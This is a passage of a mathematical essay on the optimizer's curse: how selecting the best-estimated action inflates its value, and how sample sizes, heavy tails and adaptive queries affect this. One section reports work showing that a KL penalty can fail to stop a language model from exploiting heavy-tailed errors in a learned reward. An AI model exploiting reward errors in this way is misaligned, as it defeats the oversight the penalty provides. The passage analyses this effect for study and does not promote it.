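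That method assumes normal noise, so it treats an extreme estimate as a sign of an extreme true value. A decision-maker whose sampling method occasionally makes huge errors should instead shrink extreme estimates more. Whether to believe a very high estimate depends on which has the thicker tail, the true values or the errors.

### Correcting the value of the chosen action

An analyst can also choose as usual and then subtract an estimate of the bias, instead of revising every estimate. Linville, Hobbs and Venkatesh (2001), in *Estimation of Error and Bias in Bayesian Monte Carlo Decision Analysis*, estimate the bias with the bootstrap. They resample the original draws with replacement and redo the whole decision analysis on each new sample. They then use the spread of the results to estimate the error and the shift to estimate the bias. Both were high in their examples, one of which concerns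 a proposed control structure for Lake Erie.

The ordinary bootstrap becomes unreliable when the best actions are nearly tied, which is also when the bias is largest. Two equally good actions almost always have somewhat different estimates by chance, and the bootstrap resamples as if that difference were real. The action with the lower estimate then ranks first in too few resamples, so the bootstrap underestimates the bias. More draws do not help, because the chance difference shrinks at the same rate as the noise. Berman and colleagues review modified versions that are consistent at ties, and find in simulations that the results depend heavily on tuning parameters.

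A cleaner method is to choose an action with one set of draws and estimate its value with another. Conditional on the choice, the new estimate is unbiased, and a pointwise guarantee applies to it. In an experiment, this means holding back some of the data from the choice. When a computer generates the draws, the decision-maker can use all the original ones to choose and then take fresh ones for a single query, the value of the chosen action.

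If actions vary continuously, the bias may have a simple formula. Suppose an action is a number a with utility −(a − θ)², and let v be the posterior variance of θ. The best action is the posterior mean, which has expected utility −v. With n independent draws, the action with the highest estimate is the average of the draws. Its expected regret is v/n, and the highest estimate exceeds −v by v/n on average, so the expected overestimate is 2v/n. With 100 draws, that is 2 percent of v, even though there are infinitely many actions. This bias shrinks like 1/n, whereas the bias for a fixed number of tied actions with independent errors shrinks only like 1/√n.

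Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive formulas of this type for a wide range of optimization methods that learn from data. The criterion generalizes Akaike's, which statisticians use to compare models, and removes the part of the bias proportional to 1/n. It requires solving the optimization problem only once, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation solves it again for each of the n data points, but the analyst must know the structure of the objective and of the decision rule. On a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, Iyengar and colleagues used the criterion to choose how cautious the optimizer should be. The uncorrected average underestimated the cost and five-fold cross-validation overestimated it, while the corrected curve was accurate enough to identify the best setting.

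Subtracting a bias after the choice does not reduce its regret, but it helps in deciding whether to act at all or in comparing several ways of choosing. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected estimates were the best basis for picking the better of two treatments, even where they were poor estimates of its value.

Averaging over many decisions does not remove the bias either. *The optimizer's curse* considers a decision tree in which the decision-maker first learns which of several situations they are in and then picks one of two options. If the options in every situation are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, each winning estimate is too high by 0.56σ on average. Averaging over a thousand situations makes the tree's estimated value very stable, but that value is still 0.56σ too high.

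### A small average error can hide the errors that matter

The calculations above assumed normal errors of similar size. Researchers often assume less and report only an average error over actions, such as the root-mean-square error over a test set. If a million actions have utilities between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the squared errors add up to 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100. A hundred actions could then be wrong by 1, the largest possible error, if every other estimate were exact.

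If those hundred actions are worth 0 but are estimated at 1, a maximizer will choose one of them. If the best other action is worth 0.9, the regret is 0.9. Someone who tested the estimates on a thousand randomly chosen actions would have about a 90 percent chance of finding no error.

A change of measure shows how average error relates to error at the chosen action. Let p be the reference distribution over actions, under which someone has measured the average error, and let q be the distribution from which the decision-maker selects an action. Write e(a) for Û(a) − U(a). Then

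E_q|e(a)| = E_p[(q(a)/p(a)) |e(a)|] ≤ [largest value of q(a)/p(a)] × E_p|e(a)|.

The average absolute error under p can grow by at most the largest density ratio. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the same expectation gives a bound in terms of the root-mean-square error:

E_q|e(a)| ≤ √E_p[(q(a)/p(a))²] × √E_p[e(a)²].

The expectation under the first square root is 1 plus the chi-square divergence of q from p. This expectation has the same form as ρ, the quantity that controls the accuracy of importance sampling, but with distributions over actions instead of values of θ.

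In the example, p gives each of the million actions equal weight. A decision-maker who picks at random from m of them has a factor of √(1,000,000/m). For m = 10,000 the factor is 10, so the expected error is at most 0.1. For m = 100 the factor is 100 and the bound is 1, which the expected error reaches if those 100 are the bad actions. For a maximizer who picks one action, the factor is 1,000 and the bound is 10, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1. Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the actions, are designed to keep this factor small.

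The bounds hold for any q, including one that depends on the estimates, but q has to describe the selection for one given set of errors, not the distribution of choices over repeated runs. In the earlier example, each of 100 actions is greatly overestimated in a different one percent of runs. Over many runs the maximizer chooses all of them equally often, so the distribution of its choices equals p and the density ratio is 1, even though in each run it picks the one action whose value is overestimated.

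### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Another way to limit selection is to keep the KL divergence from q to p small. Developers do this when they train a language model to maximize an imperfect learned reward and penalize the KL divergence from the new policy to the original one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty may fail to limit the exploited error if the errors are heavy-tailed.

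A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0 as t increases. For any such distribution, any M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with mean above M and KL divergence to the original below ε.

The proof, in the appendix by Kwa and colleagues, moves a small amount of probability to very large errors. Let S(t) be the probability that the error exceeds t. The proof raises that probability to c/t for some constant c, so errors above t contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/S(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/S(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases, while the mean error still rises by about c or more. Since c can be any number, this increase can be made as large as we like.

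For example, let the errors exceed t with probability 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. Raising the probability of errors above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the mean error. The new policy still behaves like the original almost always, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0003. If true utility is light-tailed, the estimated utility can rise without limit in this way while the true utility is no higher than under the original policy. The square root of the chi-square factor, however, is about 10,000 in this example, because squaring the density ratio gives great weight to actions that were extremely rare under the original policy.

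If the errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence does bound the exploited error, and the bound goes to zero as the divergence does. For errors that are normal under p with standard deviation σ, the mean error can rise by at most σ√(2 × KL divergence), which is about 0.024σ at a divergence of 0.0003. The earlier bound σ√(2 ln K) has the same form, because putting all the probability on one of K equally likely actions gives a KL divergence of ln K.

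Heavy tails in the strict sense require unbounded errors, but a similar difference appears with bounded ones. In the million-action example, raising the chance of choosing one of the hundred bad actions from 0.0001 to 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.6 and an average error of 0.1. If the errors were normal with the same root-mean-square size, the average error at that divergence could be at most about 0.011.

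Light tails do not ensure a good choice either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high true utility if the errors are light-tailed and independent of a true utility that has no upper limit. They also give an example where the result fails because the errors depend on true utility. In this example, true utility is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when true utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. As the decision-maker raises the minimum estimate an action must have, nearly all the qualifying actions come from that middle range, because a large error there is more likely than an equally large true utility. The true utility of the selected actions never gets far above 1.

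To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues sampled the rewards that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one plot was ambiguous. They acknowledge that these rewards are indirect evidence about the errors, and that errors and true utility are probably dependent. When posterior expectations are estimated by sampling, the error is bounded if the utility has a finite range, but if that range is huge, a few errors can still be large enough to mislead a maximizer.

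### Errors that actions share

These calculations treat errors as separate, but in practice the same set of draws is usually used for every query. If an unlucky sample raises all the estimates by the same amount, the ranking does not change. An error of 0.01 shared by every action produces a root-mean-square error of 0.01 and no regret.

When the same n independent draws are used to estimate the utilities of both actions, the error in the difference Û(a) − Û(a′) has variance Var[u(a, θ) − u(a′, θ)]/n. This can be far smaller than the variance of either estimate if the two utilities rise and fall together. Suppose K equally good actions have normal errors with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. Each error is then a shared part with variance rσ² plus a separate part with variance (1 − r)σ². The shared part averages to zero and does not affect the choice, so the expected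 overestimate is √(1 − r) times its value for independent errors. With a million actions, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.99 reduces the expected overestimate from 4.86σ to 0.49σ.

Computing several estimates from the same data reduces the upward bias in their maximum but cannot reverse it. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) considers K running totals computed from one sequence of observations, such as the scores of several machine learning models on the same validation set. If each total has mean zero, then by Jensen's inequality the expected maximum is zero or positive, however the totals are correlated.

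Shared draws also do not always produce similar errors. If one action pays €30 when the computer is in good condition and another pays €30 when it is in poor condition, a sample with too many "good" draws raises one estimate and lowers the other by the same amount. The variance of the error in their difference is then twice what separate sets of draws would give. The estimate for repairing the computer has no error, so it has no error in common with the estimate for doing nothing. The bets on the drawn points in the previous section also shared draws, yet in every run the maximizer found one whose estimate was too high by 1.

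## How the number of draws must grow with the number of actions

A bound that holds for each action separately also gives a bound for all of them at once, at the price of a higher failure probability. Let all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and take n independent draws from the posterior. For any one action, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|Û(a) − U(a)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Adding up the failure probabilities, a step known as the union bound, shows that with K actions the probability that any estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2K exp(−2nε²). This is no more than δ if

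n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Set of actions | Sufficient number of draws |
|---|---|
| One action | 740 |
| A thousand | 2,120 |
| A million | 3,500 |
| A trillion | 6,260 |
| All combinations of 1,000 yes-or-no choices (about 10³⁰¹) | 139,000 |

The union bound holds however the errors of different actions are related, so the decision-maker can use the same 3,500 draws for all million actions. The decision-maker averages each action's utility over those draws and chooses the action with the highest average, a procedure operations researchers call sample average approximation.

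Halving ε multiplies the required number of draws n by four, whereas squaring the number of actions K less than doubles n, because it only doubles ln K. With a million actions and a tolerance of 0.05 as the starting point, tightening the tolerance to 0.025 raises the requirement to 14,000 draws, while increasing the number of actions to a trillion raises it to only 6,260. Since regret can be twice the largest error, 14,000 is also the number of draws this formula gives for a regret of at most 0.05. From the same starting point, reducing δ from 5 percent to one in a million adds about 2,160 draws.

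The formula gives the number of draws but doesn't cover the computation needed to find the highest estimate. No computer can go through 10³⁰¹ averages one by one. If a search stops at an action whose estimate is within γ of the highest, the earlier argument gives a regret of at most 2ε + γ. The search can use earlier estimates to choose which actions to try next, as long as K counts every action it could have reached.

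Farias, Li and Sinha (2020) study such a problem in *Optimizing Offer Sets in Sub-Linear Time*. A website shows a visitor up to k of N items without knowing the visitor's tastes, and the utility is the probability that the visitor opens at least one. The number of possible selections is at most roughly Nᵏ, which has logarithm k ln N. Accordingly, they find that a sample of order k log N visitor types is large enough. For ten items out of a million, the formula above gives about 25,300 draws.

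One can search the selections by repeatedly adding the item that raises the estimate most. Because each item helps less when added to a larger selection, this greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of the highest estimate. Its running time is proportional to k × N × the number of draws, so extra draws lengthen the search as well as the sampling. Farias and colleagues consider the search too slow for a website with millions of items.

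### When the logarithm is unavoidable

When the actions' utilities are independent, the union bound requires only slightly more draws than necessary, even though it adds up failure probabilities as if no two estimates ever failed together. Suppose that under the posterior each of K actions independently has utility 0 or 1 with equal probability. The errors are then independent and approximately normal with standard deviation 1/(2√n), so for large K the largest is about √(2 ln K)/(2√n). Setting this equal to ε gives n ≈ ln K/(2ε²), the leading term of the formula. For a million such actions and ε = δ = 0.05, the normal approximation requires about 2,970 draws, compared with 3,500 from the bound.

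A cleverer rule than taking the highest average would not remove the logarithm. In *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, Yang and Yuan (2026) consider every rule that sees n independent, normally distributed payoff vectors and then picks an action whose payoff is linear in them. They measure each rule by its expected regret under the least favorable mean payoffs. The smallest such regret that any rule can achieve lies between 0.29W/√n and 2W/√n, where W is the Gaussian width of the set of actions, the expected maximum over the set when the payoffs are pure noise. The regret of sample average approximation also stays below the upper limit.

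For K independent actions with standard deviation σ, W is σ times the expected maximum of K standard normal variables, which grows like √(2 ln K). A worst-case expected regret of ε therefore requires a number of draws proportional to σ² ln K/ε² under any rule that learns about the expected utilities only from the draws. A decision-maker who can also use the formula for the posterior density may need fewer draws, or none if the integral is easy to compute.

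The utilities in a large set of actions are rarely independent. Suppose each of the 1,000 yes-or-no choices has its own payoff between 0 and 1, which depends only on θ and the answer to that choice, and the utility of a combination is the average of its 1,000 payoffs. The error for a combination is then the average of its 1,000 payoff errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Only 2,000 payoffs need to be estimated, two for each choice, so 2,260 draws are enough for all 10³⁰¹ combinations.

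### Continuous actions

If an action is a setting of d continuous parameters, K is infinite and the formula cannot be applied directly. But a finite set of actions can represent the rest if similar actions have similar utilities. Suppose the actions are the points of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and, for every θ, the utilities of two actions differ by at most the distance between them.

Choose a net, a finite set of actions such that every action lies within a distance v of some member. If a′ is the member nearest to a, then

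|Û(a) − U(a)| ≤ |Û(a) − Û(a′)| + |Û(a′) − U(a′)| + |U(a′) − U(a)| ≤ |Û(a′) − U(a′)| + 2v.

With v = ε/4, an error of at most ε/2 on the net ensures an error of at most ε everywhere.

We can build a net by picking points of the ball one at a time, each more than v away from all earlier ones, until no further point fits. Balls of radius v/2 around the chosen points do not overlap, and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + v/2. Comparing volumes shows there are at most (1 + 2/v)ᵈ points, which is no more than (3/v)ᵈ when v ≤ 1. The covering number is the size of the smallest net, so it has the same upper bound.

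For ε = 0.05, v is 0.0125 and 3/v is 240. With 1,000 parameters the net has at most 240¹⁰⁰⁰ members, and applying the union bound to them with a tolerance of 0.025 gives

n ≥ [1,000 × ln 240 + ln(2/0.05)] / (2 × 0.025²) ≈ 4.4 million.

The number of draws grows only linearly with the number of parameters, even though the size of the net grows exponentially. Sinha and Chakrabarty (2024), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo in Sample Average Approximation*, use the same kind of net and cite the general rate, which is proportional to d log(1/ε)/ε² for a fixed failure probability.

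*Identifying Effective Scenarios for Sample Average Approximation* (2019) calls sample sizes of this kind impractical, especially when each draw enlarges an optimization problem that is already hard to solve. The 4.4 million is partly due to a crude division of the tolerance, and a finer net, with v = 0.0015, reduces it to about 1.7 million.

More structure in the utilities can reduce the required number of draws much further. Suppose the parameter θ and the action a are both vectors of length at most 1, and the utility is (1 + a·θ)/2, where a·θ is the dot product. These utilities lie between 0 and 1 and have a slope of at most one half. The largest error over all actions is half the distance between the average of the draws and the posterior mean of θ. With n draws, the mean square of this error is at most 1/(4n). By Markov's inequality, 2,000 draws therefore keep the largest error below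 0.05 with 95 percent probability, whatever the dimension of θ.

The net misses this saving because it measures how far apart the actions are, and not how differently they can behave on the draws. Rademacher complexity measures the latter. Give each draw θᵢ a random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the action whose utilities match the signs best. The complexity is

E[sup |s₁u(a, θ₁) + … + sₙu(a, θₙ)|],

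and the expected largest error is at most 2/n times this quantity. For a single action with utilities between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most √n, so the bound falls like 1/√n. For the linear utilities it is also at most √n. But for the earlier bets that pay 1 on an arbitrary finite set of points and −1 elsewhere, some bet matches every sign under a continuous posterior, so the complexity is n and the bound never falls.

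A simpler measure for bets that pay 0 or 1 is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of values of θ on which the bets can produce every possible pattern of payoffs. Bets that θ is below some threshold have VC dimension 1, because no such bet pays at the larger of two values and not at the smaller. If the VC dimension is v, the bets can produce at most (n + 1)ᵛ patterns on n draws, which is far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible patterns when n is large. An infinite set of bets then behaves much like a finite one, and on the order of [v + ln(1/δ)]/ε² draws are enough. Bets on arbitrary finite sets of points have infinite VC dimension.

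### Draws from a Markov chain

For a finite set of actions, or a net, the argument changes little when the draws are correlated. The same spectral gap applies to every action. Under the Hoeffding-type inequality of Fan and colleagues, 20 steps of the computer chain count as one independent draw, so a million actions require 70,000 steps instead of 3,500 independent draws. Starting the chain in "good" instead of drawing its first state from the posterior adds about 3,700 steps.

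In *Rademacher complexity for Markov chains*, Bertail and Portier (2018) obtain uniform bounds for infinite sets of actions by cutting the run into blocks at random steps where the new state does not depend on the earlier ones. In the computer chain, these are the steps that take a fresh draw. Each step does so with probability 2/21, so a run of 20,000 steps breaks into about 1,900 blocks with an average length of 10.5. In most chains such steps are less obvious, but a standard construction creates them by writing some of the chain's moves as a mixture of two distributions, one of which does not depend on the current state.

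The blocks are independent, so the sum of the utilities over a block can replace the utility at a single draw in the definition of Rademacher complexity. But a block can be arbitrarily long, so its sum has no upper limit even when the utility is bounded. Bertail and Portier set a cutoff on block length and treat longer blocks separately. These blocks contribute very little if the probability of a long block falls exponentially with its length.

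The method applies to a Metropolis chain whose posterior has a bounded density on a bounded convex region, and whose proposal density is at least some positive constant at every nearby point. The utilities are bounded, and their covering number grows only as a power of 1/v as the net becomes finer. The expected largest error is then at most D√(max(1, log log n)/n) for some constant D. The extra factor compared with 1/√n is only about 1.6 after a million steps. The same bound implies that the endpoints of Bayesian credible intervals converge at this rate, simultaneously for a range of probability levels, if the posterior density is positive at those endpoints.

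The theorem gives the rate at which the largest error shrinks but not the number of steps to run, because of its constants. D depends on how long past states influence the chain, and the version of the theorem that bounds the probability of a large error contains another constant, which Bertail and Portier describe as difficult to make explicit.

Doss and Park avoid unknown constants by estimating the margin from the run itself. They want the posterior expectation of one quantity under every prior in a family indexed by a setting h, which plays the part that the action plays here. A single chain provides the draws, and weights adapt them to each prior. Their simultaneous band contains the whole curve with 95 percent probability. To construct it, they:

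1. divide a run of n steps into M consecutive batches and estimate the curve from each batch;
2. record, for each batch, the largest distance over all h between its curve and the curve from the full run, multiplied by √(n/M);
3. take the 95th percentile of these M numbers, divide it by √n, and use the result as the margin at every h.

The second step takes the maximum over h inside each batch, so the margin accounts for the search. The band is valid only in the limit as both the number of batches and their length go to infinity.

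One example is a model that sorts the words of 23 Wikipedia articles about wild cats into topics. It is used to estimate the posterior probability that the articles on the Pampas cat and the Pantanal cat have nearly the same mix of topics. The estimate varies from 0.55 to 0.97 over a fairly small range of prior settings. A run of 500,000 steps, split into 707 batches, gave a band narrow enough to be useful, but a run of 50,000 steps did not.

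Doss and Park also study how to choose the best member of a family, in their case the prior setting that makes the observed data most probable. Under further smoothness conditions, the estimated location of the peak is approximately normal around the true location, with an error of order 1/√n that is larger when the curve is flatter near the peak. If the curve represented expected utility, the regret would be only of order 1/n, because a smooth curve changes very little near its maximum.

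### Comparing actions on the same draws

A decision-maker who only wants a low regret can work with differences in utility instead of the utilities themselves. The best action b is fixed before sampling. An action a whose regret exceeds ε can be chosen over b only if the average of u(b, θ) − u(a, θ) over the draws is zero or negative, although its true expectation exceeds ε. If no two utilities ever differ by more than r at the same θ, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−nε²/(2r²)). There are fewer than K such comparisons, so

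n ≥ 2r² ln(K/δ) / ε²

draws are enough to keep the regret at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

With r = 1 and a million actions, the formula gives 13,400 draws for ε = δ = 0.05, only slightly fewer than the 14,000 from the uniform bound. But if the actions are variants of one plan, and their utilities at any given θ all lie within 0.1 of one another, then r = 0.1 and 135 draws are enough. The estimates themselves may be off by more than 0.05, since 135 draws leave a standard error of up to 0.043 in the part that all the utilities share, but that part cancels when actions are compared. With separate draws for each action, a similar argument gives 6,700 draws per action, or 6.7 billion in all.

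The cancellation depends on evaluating all the utilities at the same θ. In *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation* (2025), where a firm chooses which products to offer, each draw is therefore a whole vector of random utilities from their joint distribution. *Multi-component Maintenance Optimization* (2019) uses a sample-size formula from Shapiro and colleagues that replaces the assumption of a finite range with a condition on the tails of the distribution. The condition applies only to actions whose regret exceeds ε, because regret of at most ε is acceptable.

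If b beats every other action by at least g, the probability of choosing a different one is at most K exp(−ng²/(2r²)), which falls exponentially with n. Yang and Yuan show that the rate at which expected regret falls can vary widely between problems. For yes-or-no choices with separate payoffs, it falls exponentially when every choice has a clear right answer. When some choices are balanced to within an amount of order 1/√n, the worst-case regret is of order 1/√n. For one rounded set of actions in two dimensions, the regret can be of order 1/√n, 1/n or 1/n², depending on the mean payoffs. Sample average approximation attains each of these rates when the payoffs are normally distributed, and using it doesn't require knowing in advance which rate applies.

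More draws of θ do not reduce bias in the utilities themselves. This bias arises when the utility at each θ depends on a further expectation that must be simulated, for example when a plan incurs a penalty that rises steeply with its risk of failure given θ. A finite simulation inside each draw estimates that risk with some noise, which the steep penalty turns into bias. Sinha and Chakrabarty report that the total computation needed to reach a regret of ε then grows like 1/ε⁴, or 1/ε³ for smooth utilities, instead of 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.05, this multiplies the computation by 400 or 20, before constants.

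Their remedy, multilevel Monte Carlo, again relies on shared randomness. It estimates a crude version of the utility with many draws that each take little computation, then adds corrections, each the average difference between one version and the next finer one. Both versions in a difference use the same underlying draw, so they are usually close and the difference has little variance. Each correction therefore needs only a few of the draws that take more computation. Under mild conditions, this reduces the total computation to about what it would be without bias.

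### Utilities with heavy tails

All these counts assume that the utilities, or the differences between them, are bounded or have light tails. If a utility has a finite range R instead of 1, the first formula holds with ε/R in place of ε, so the number of draws grows with R². If all that is known is that the variance is at most σ², Chebyshev's inequality gives P(|Û(a) − U(a)| > ε) ≤ σ²/(nε²), and the union bound then gives

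n ≥ Kσ² / (δε²).

This grows in proportion to K, not ln K. For σ = 0.5, a million actions would require two billion draws.

The growth is real, not just an artifact of a weak inequality. Suppose each action has utility 200 with probability 0.00000625 and 0 otherwise, which gives an expected utility of 0.00125 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In 3,500 draws, a single draw of 200 raises the average to 0.057, an error of more than 0.05. Any given action has an error this large in about 2.2 percent of runs. If the draws for different actions are independent, at least one of 100 actions has such an error in 89 percent of runs, and among a million actions about 21,600 do on average. For bounded utilities, the same number of draws was enough to make even one such error among a million actions unlikely.

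Median-of-means restores the logarithm with a different way of averaging. The analyst splits the draws into B batches, averages the utility within each batch, and takes the median of the B averages. With 4σ²/ε² draws in each batch, Chebyshev's inequality shows that a batch average is off by more than ε with probability at most 1/4. The median is off by that much only if at least half of the batches are, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−B/8). Applying the union bound to K actions gives B ≥ 8 ln(K/δ), so that a total of

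n ≥ 32σ² ln(K/δ) / ε²

draws is enough, up to rounding. The next table compares the methods for ε = δ = 0.05. The middle column holds for any utilities between 0 and 1, none of which can have a standard deviation above 0.5.

| Number of actions | Plain average, utilities between 0 and 1 | Plain average, σ = 0.5 and no other limit | Median-of-means, σ = 0.5 and no other limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 2,000 | 9,600 |
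| 1,000 | 2,120 | 2 million | 32,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 2 billion | 54,000 |

By these bounds, median-of-means needs more draws than the plain average when there are fewer than about nine actions, and far fewer draws when there are many. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (2025) extends the analysis from finite lists to general classes of functions, where the number of draws depends on the complexity of the class.

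When actions share draws, an error common to two actions need not cancel when their estimates are compared, because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences. An analyst can avoid this by applying median-of-means to the difference in utility for each pair of actions. A million actions form about 500 billion pairs, but the number of draws grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs, so it rises from 54,000 to about 96,000. σ is now the standard deviation of the differences, which may be much smaller.

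Truncation also limits the influence of extreme draws. Yang and Yuan cap each payoff at log²(n + 1) in absolute value, about 48 for n = 1,000 draws, before averaging and optimizing. They consider the worst case over all distributions whose KL divergence to a reference distribution is at most of order 1/n. If the reference distribution has exponentially falling tails and the regret is very insensitive to small errors, the capped rule has a worst-case expected regret of order 1/n². Ordinary sample average approximation achieves only order 1/n, because rare extreme draws dominate its expected regret. The cap's effect depends on the units and zero point of the payoffs, so for a given n, two analysts who measure the same payoffs in euros and in cents may choose different actions.

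## Searches that use earlier estimates to pick the next action

The sample sizes in the previous section cover a search that tries actions in any order, provided that K counts every action the search could have reached. If the queries are fixed before sampling, K is the number of queries. K can be far larger if the search uses earlier estimates to choose the next action, as most optimization methods do. Such a search makes adaptive queries, which depend on earlier answers and therefore on the draws. A pointwise guarantee does not cover them.

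### A majority vote that fits the draws

Suppose a decision-maker has 1,000 independent draws from a posterior. Divide the possible values of θ into a million cells of equal posterior probability. Then create 1,000 actions by tossing a fair coin for each action in each cell. The action has utility +1 in the cells where its coin lands heads and −1 in the others, so its true expected utility is almost certainly within a few thousandths of zero. The search then takes four steps:

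1. Estimate the expected utility of each action by averaging over the 1,000 draws.
2. Wherever an estimate is negative, replace the action by its opposite, which pays +1 where the original paid −1 and the reverse. No estimate is now below zero.
3. Form a new action by majority vote. At each θ it pays +1 if most of the 1,000 actions pay +1 there, and −1 if most pay −1, with a coin toss to settle ties.
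4. Estimate the expected utility of the new action from the same draws.

Each estimate in the first step has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or 0.032. After the sign flips, the estimates average √(2/π) × 0.032, about 0.025. Across the draws, the sum of the 1,000 actions' utilities therefore has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 32. This sum is positive with probability 0.79, so the majority vote has utility +1 at about 79 percent of the draws and −1 at the rest, which makes its estimate about 0.58.

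In a cell that contains no draw, the flips are unrelated to the coin tosses, so the vote is as likely to yield −1 as +1 and its true expected utility is about zero. If a safe action worth 0.5 is also available, a maximizer still chooses the vote and loses about 0.5 in expected utility.

If the decision-maker had instead fixed all 1,001 queries in advance, every error would have been within 0.15 with 95 percent probability. With 1,000 draws, the two cases compare as follows:

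| Queries before the vote | Overestimate of the vote | 95 percent margin for a fixed list of the same total length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

When the number of queries k is well below n, the overestimate is about 0.64√(k/n). The margin for a fixed list grows only like √(ln k/n).

Only the last query in this search depends on earlier answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, study a similar attack on machine learning test sets, where each query returns a classifier's accuracy. Their attack gives more weight to classifiers that scored better, much as boosting does when it combines weak predictors into a strong one. In our example, weighting each action by its estimate would raise the estimate for the vote to about 0.68.

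An analyst can also overestimate an action's utility without trying to exploit the draws. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which θ consists of d independent standard normal numbers. An action is a list of d weights whose squares add up to 1, and its utility is the weighted sum of the d numbers, so every action has a true expected utility of zero. The analyst estimates the mean of each number from n draws and gives it a weight of 1/√d with the same sign as the estimate. The same draws then give an estimated utility for this action that averages √(2/π) × √(d/n), which is 0.80 when d equals n.

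### Counting the actions a search could have reached

The majority vote is consistent with the union bound. The search could have ended at any of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ actions, because each of the 1,000 signs could have gone either way. A uniform bound holds over all of them, but with 1,000 draws its margin is 1.18. That margin does not limit the vote's error, which cannot exceed 1 anyway because the action has utilities of ±1 and a true expected utility of zero. Reducing the margin to 0.15 would take about 62,000 draws.

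In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) represent a search as a tree. The first query is the root, and each possible answer leads to the query the search would make next. The tree is fixed before the draws are made, so the union bound applies to all the queries in it. If every answer is rounded to one of m values, k queries can produce mᵏ sequences of answers. The logarithm of this number is k ln m, so the number of draws needed grows in proportion to k instead of ln k.

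This growth is unavoidable for plain averages. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024), the worst error for k queries is already of order √(k/n) with two rounds of queries, when the second round depends on the answers to the first.

If answers aren't rounded, two queries are enough to produce the largest possible error, because the first answer can encode all the draws. Suppose the first action yields 1,001⁻ⁱ in the ith cell. When the total over the 1,000 draws is written in base 1,001, its digits are the numbers of draws in each cell. The search can then bet on exactly the cells that contain draws.

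A method can keep the tree small by revealing less. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine learning competitions, releases a new estimate only if it beats the previous record by a set step, and otherwise repeats the record. It also suits a decision-maker who only needs to know the value of the best action so far. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.05, the record can change only about 20 times. By Blum and Hardt's count of the tree, about 81,000 draws are then enough to keep the record within 0.1 of the true expected utility of the best action tried, with 95 percent probability, over a million adaptive queries. This guarantee holds only if the search uses nothing except the released numbers. The majority-vote search would fail under this rule, because the released numbers would reveal almost none of the signs.

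### Adding noise to the answers

Dwork and colleagues found that adding random noise to every answer makes it possible to answer many more adaptive queries accurately. In the majority-vote search, suppose the method adds normal noise with standard deviation σ = 0.07 to each estimate, which is more than twice the sampling error. The noise then determines many of the signs, and the vote's average over the draws falls from 0.58 to about 0.26. But the largest error among the first 1,000 answers rises from about 0.11 to about 0.26.

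When the noise is much larger than the sampling error, the vote's average over the draws is about 0.64√k/(nσ). To keep both this value and the noise near a tolerance ε, σ has to be about ε and n about √k/ε². Plain averages need n to be about k/ε².

That calculation covers only one search. The general proof uses differential privacy, a property computer scientists defined to protect confidential databases. In its simplest form, it requires that replacing any one draw change the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of eˢ, for some small s. Anything a search computes from the answers, including its choice of the next action, also has this property.

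Let c be the action that the search picks, and let θ₁ be the first draw. If the search had used a fresh draw in place of θ₁, it would have picked each action with nearly the same probability. Its choice would then have been independent of θ₁, so the expected utility of the chosen action at θ₁ would have equaled its true expected utility. The same argument applies to every other draw. For utilities between 0 and 1, the average of u(c, θ) over the draws therefore exceeds U(c) by at most eˢ − 1 in expectation, or about 0.051 when s is 0.05.

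Later papers improved the accuracy of this approach. Bassily, Smith and colleagues (2015) proved in *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* that on the order of √k/ε² draws are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Feldman and Steinke (2017) scaled the noise to the standard deviation of each query in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*. Each answer is then roughly as accurate as an average over n/√k fresh draws. With a million draws and a million queries, this is equivalent to about 1,000 fresh draws per query, whereas splitting the draws among the queries would leave only one for each.

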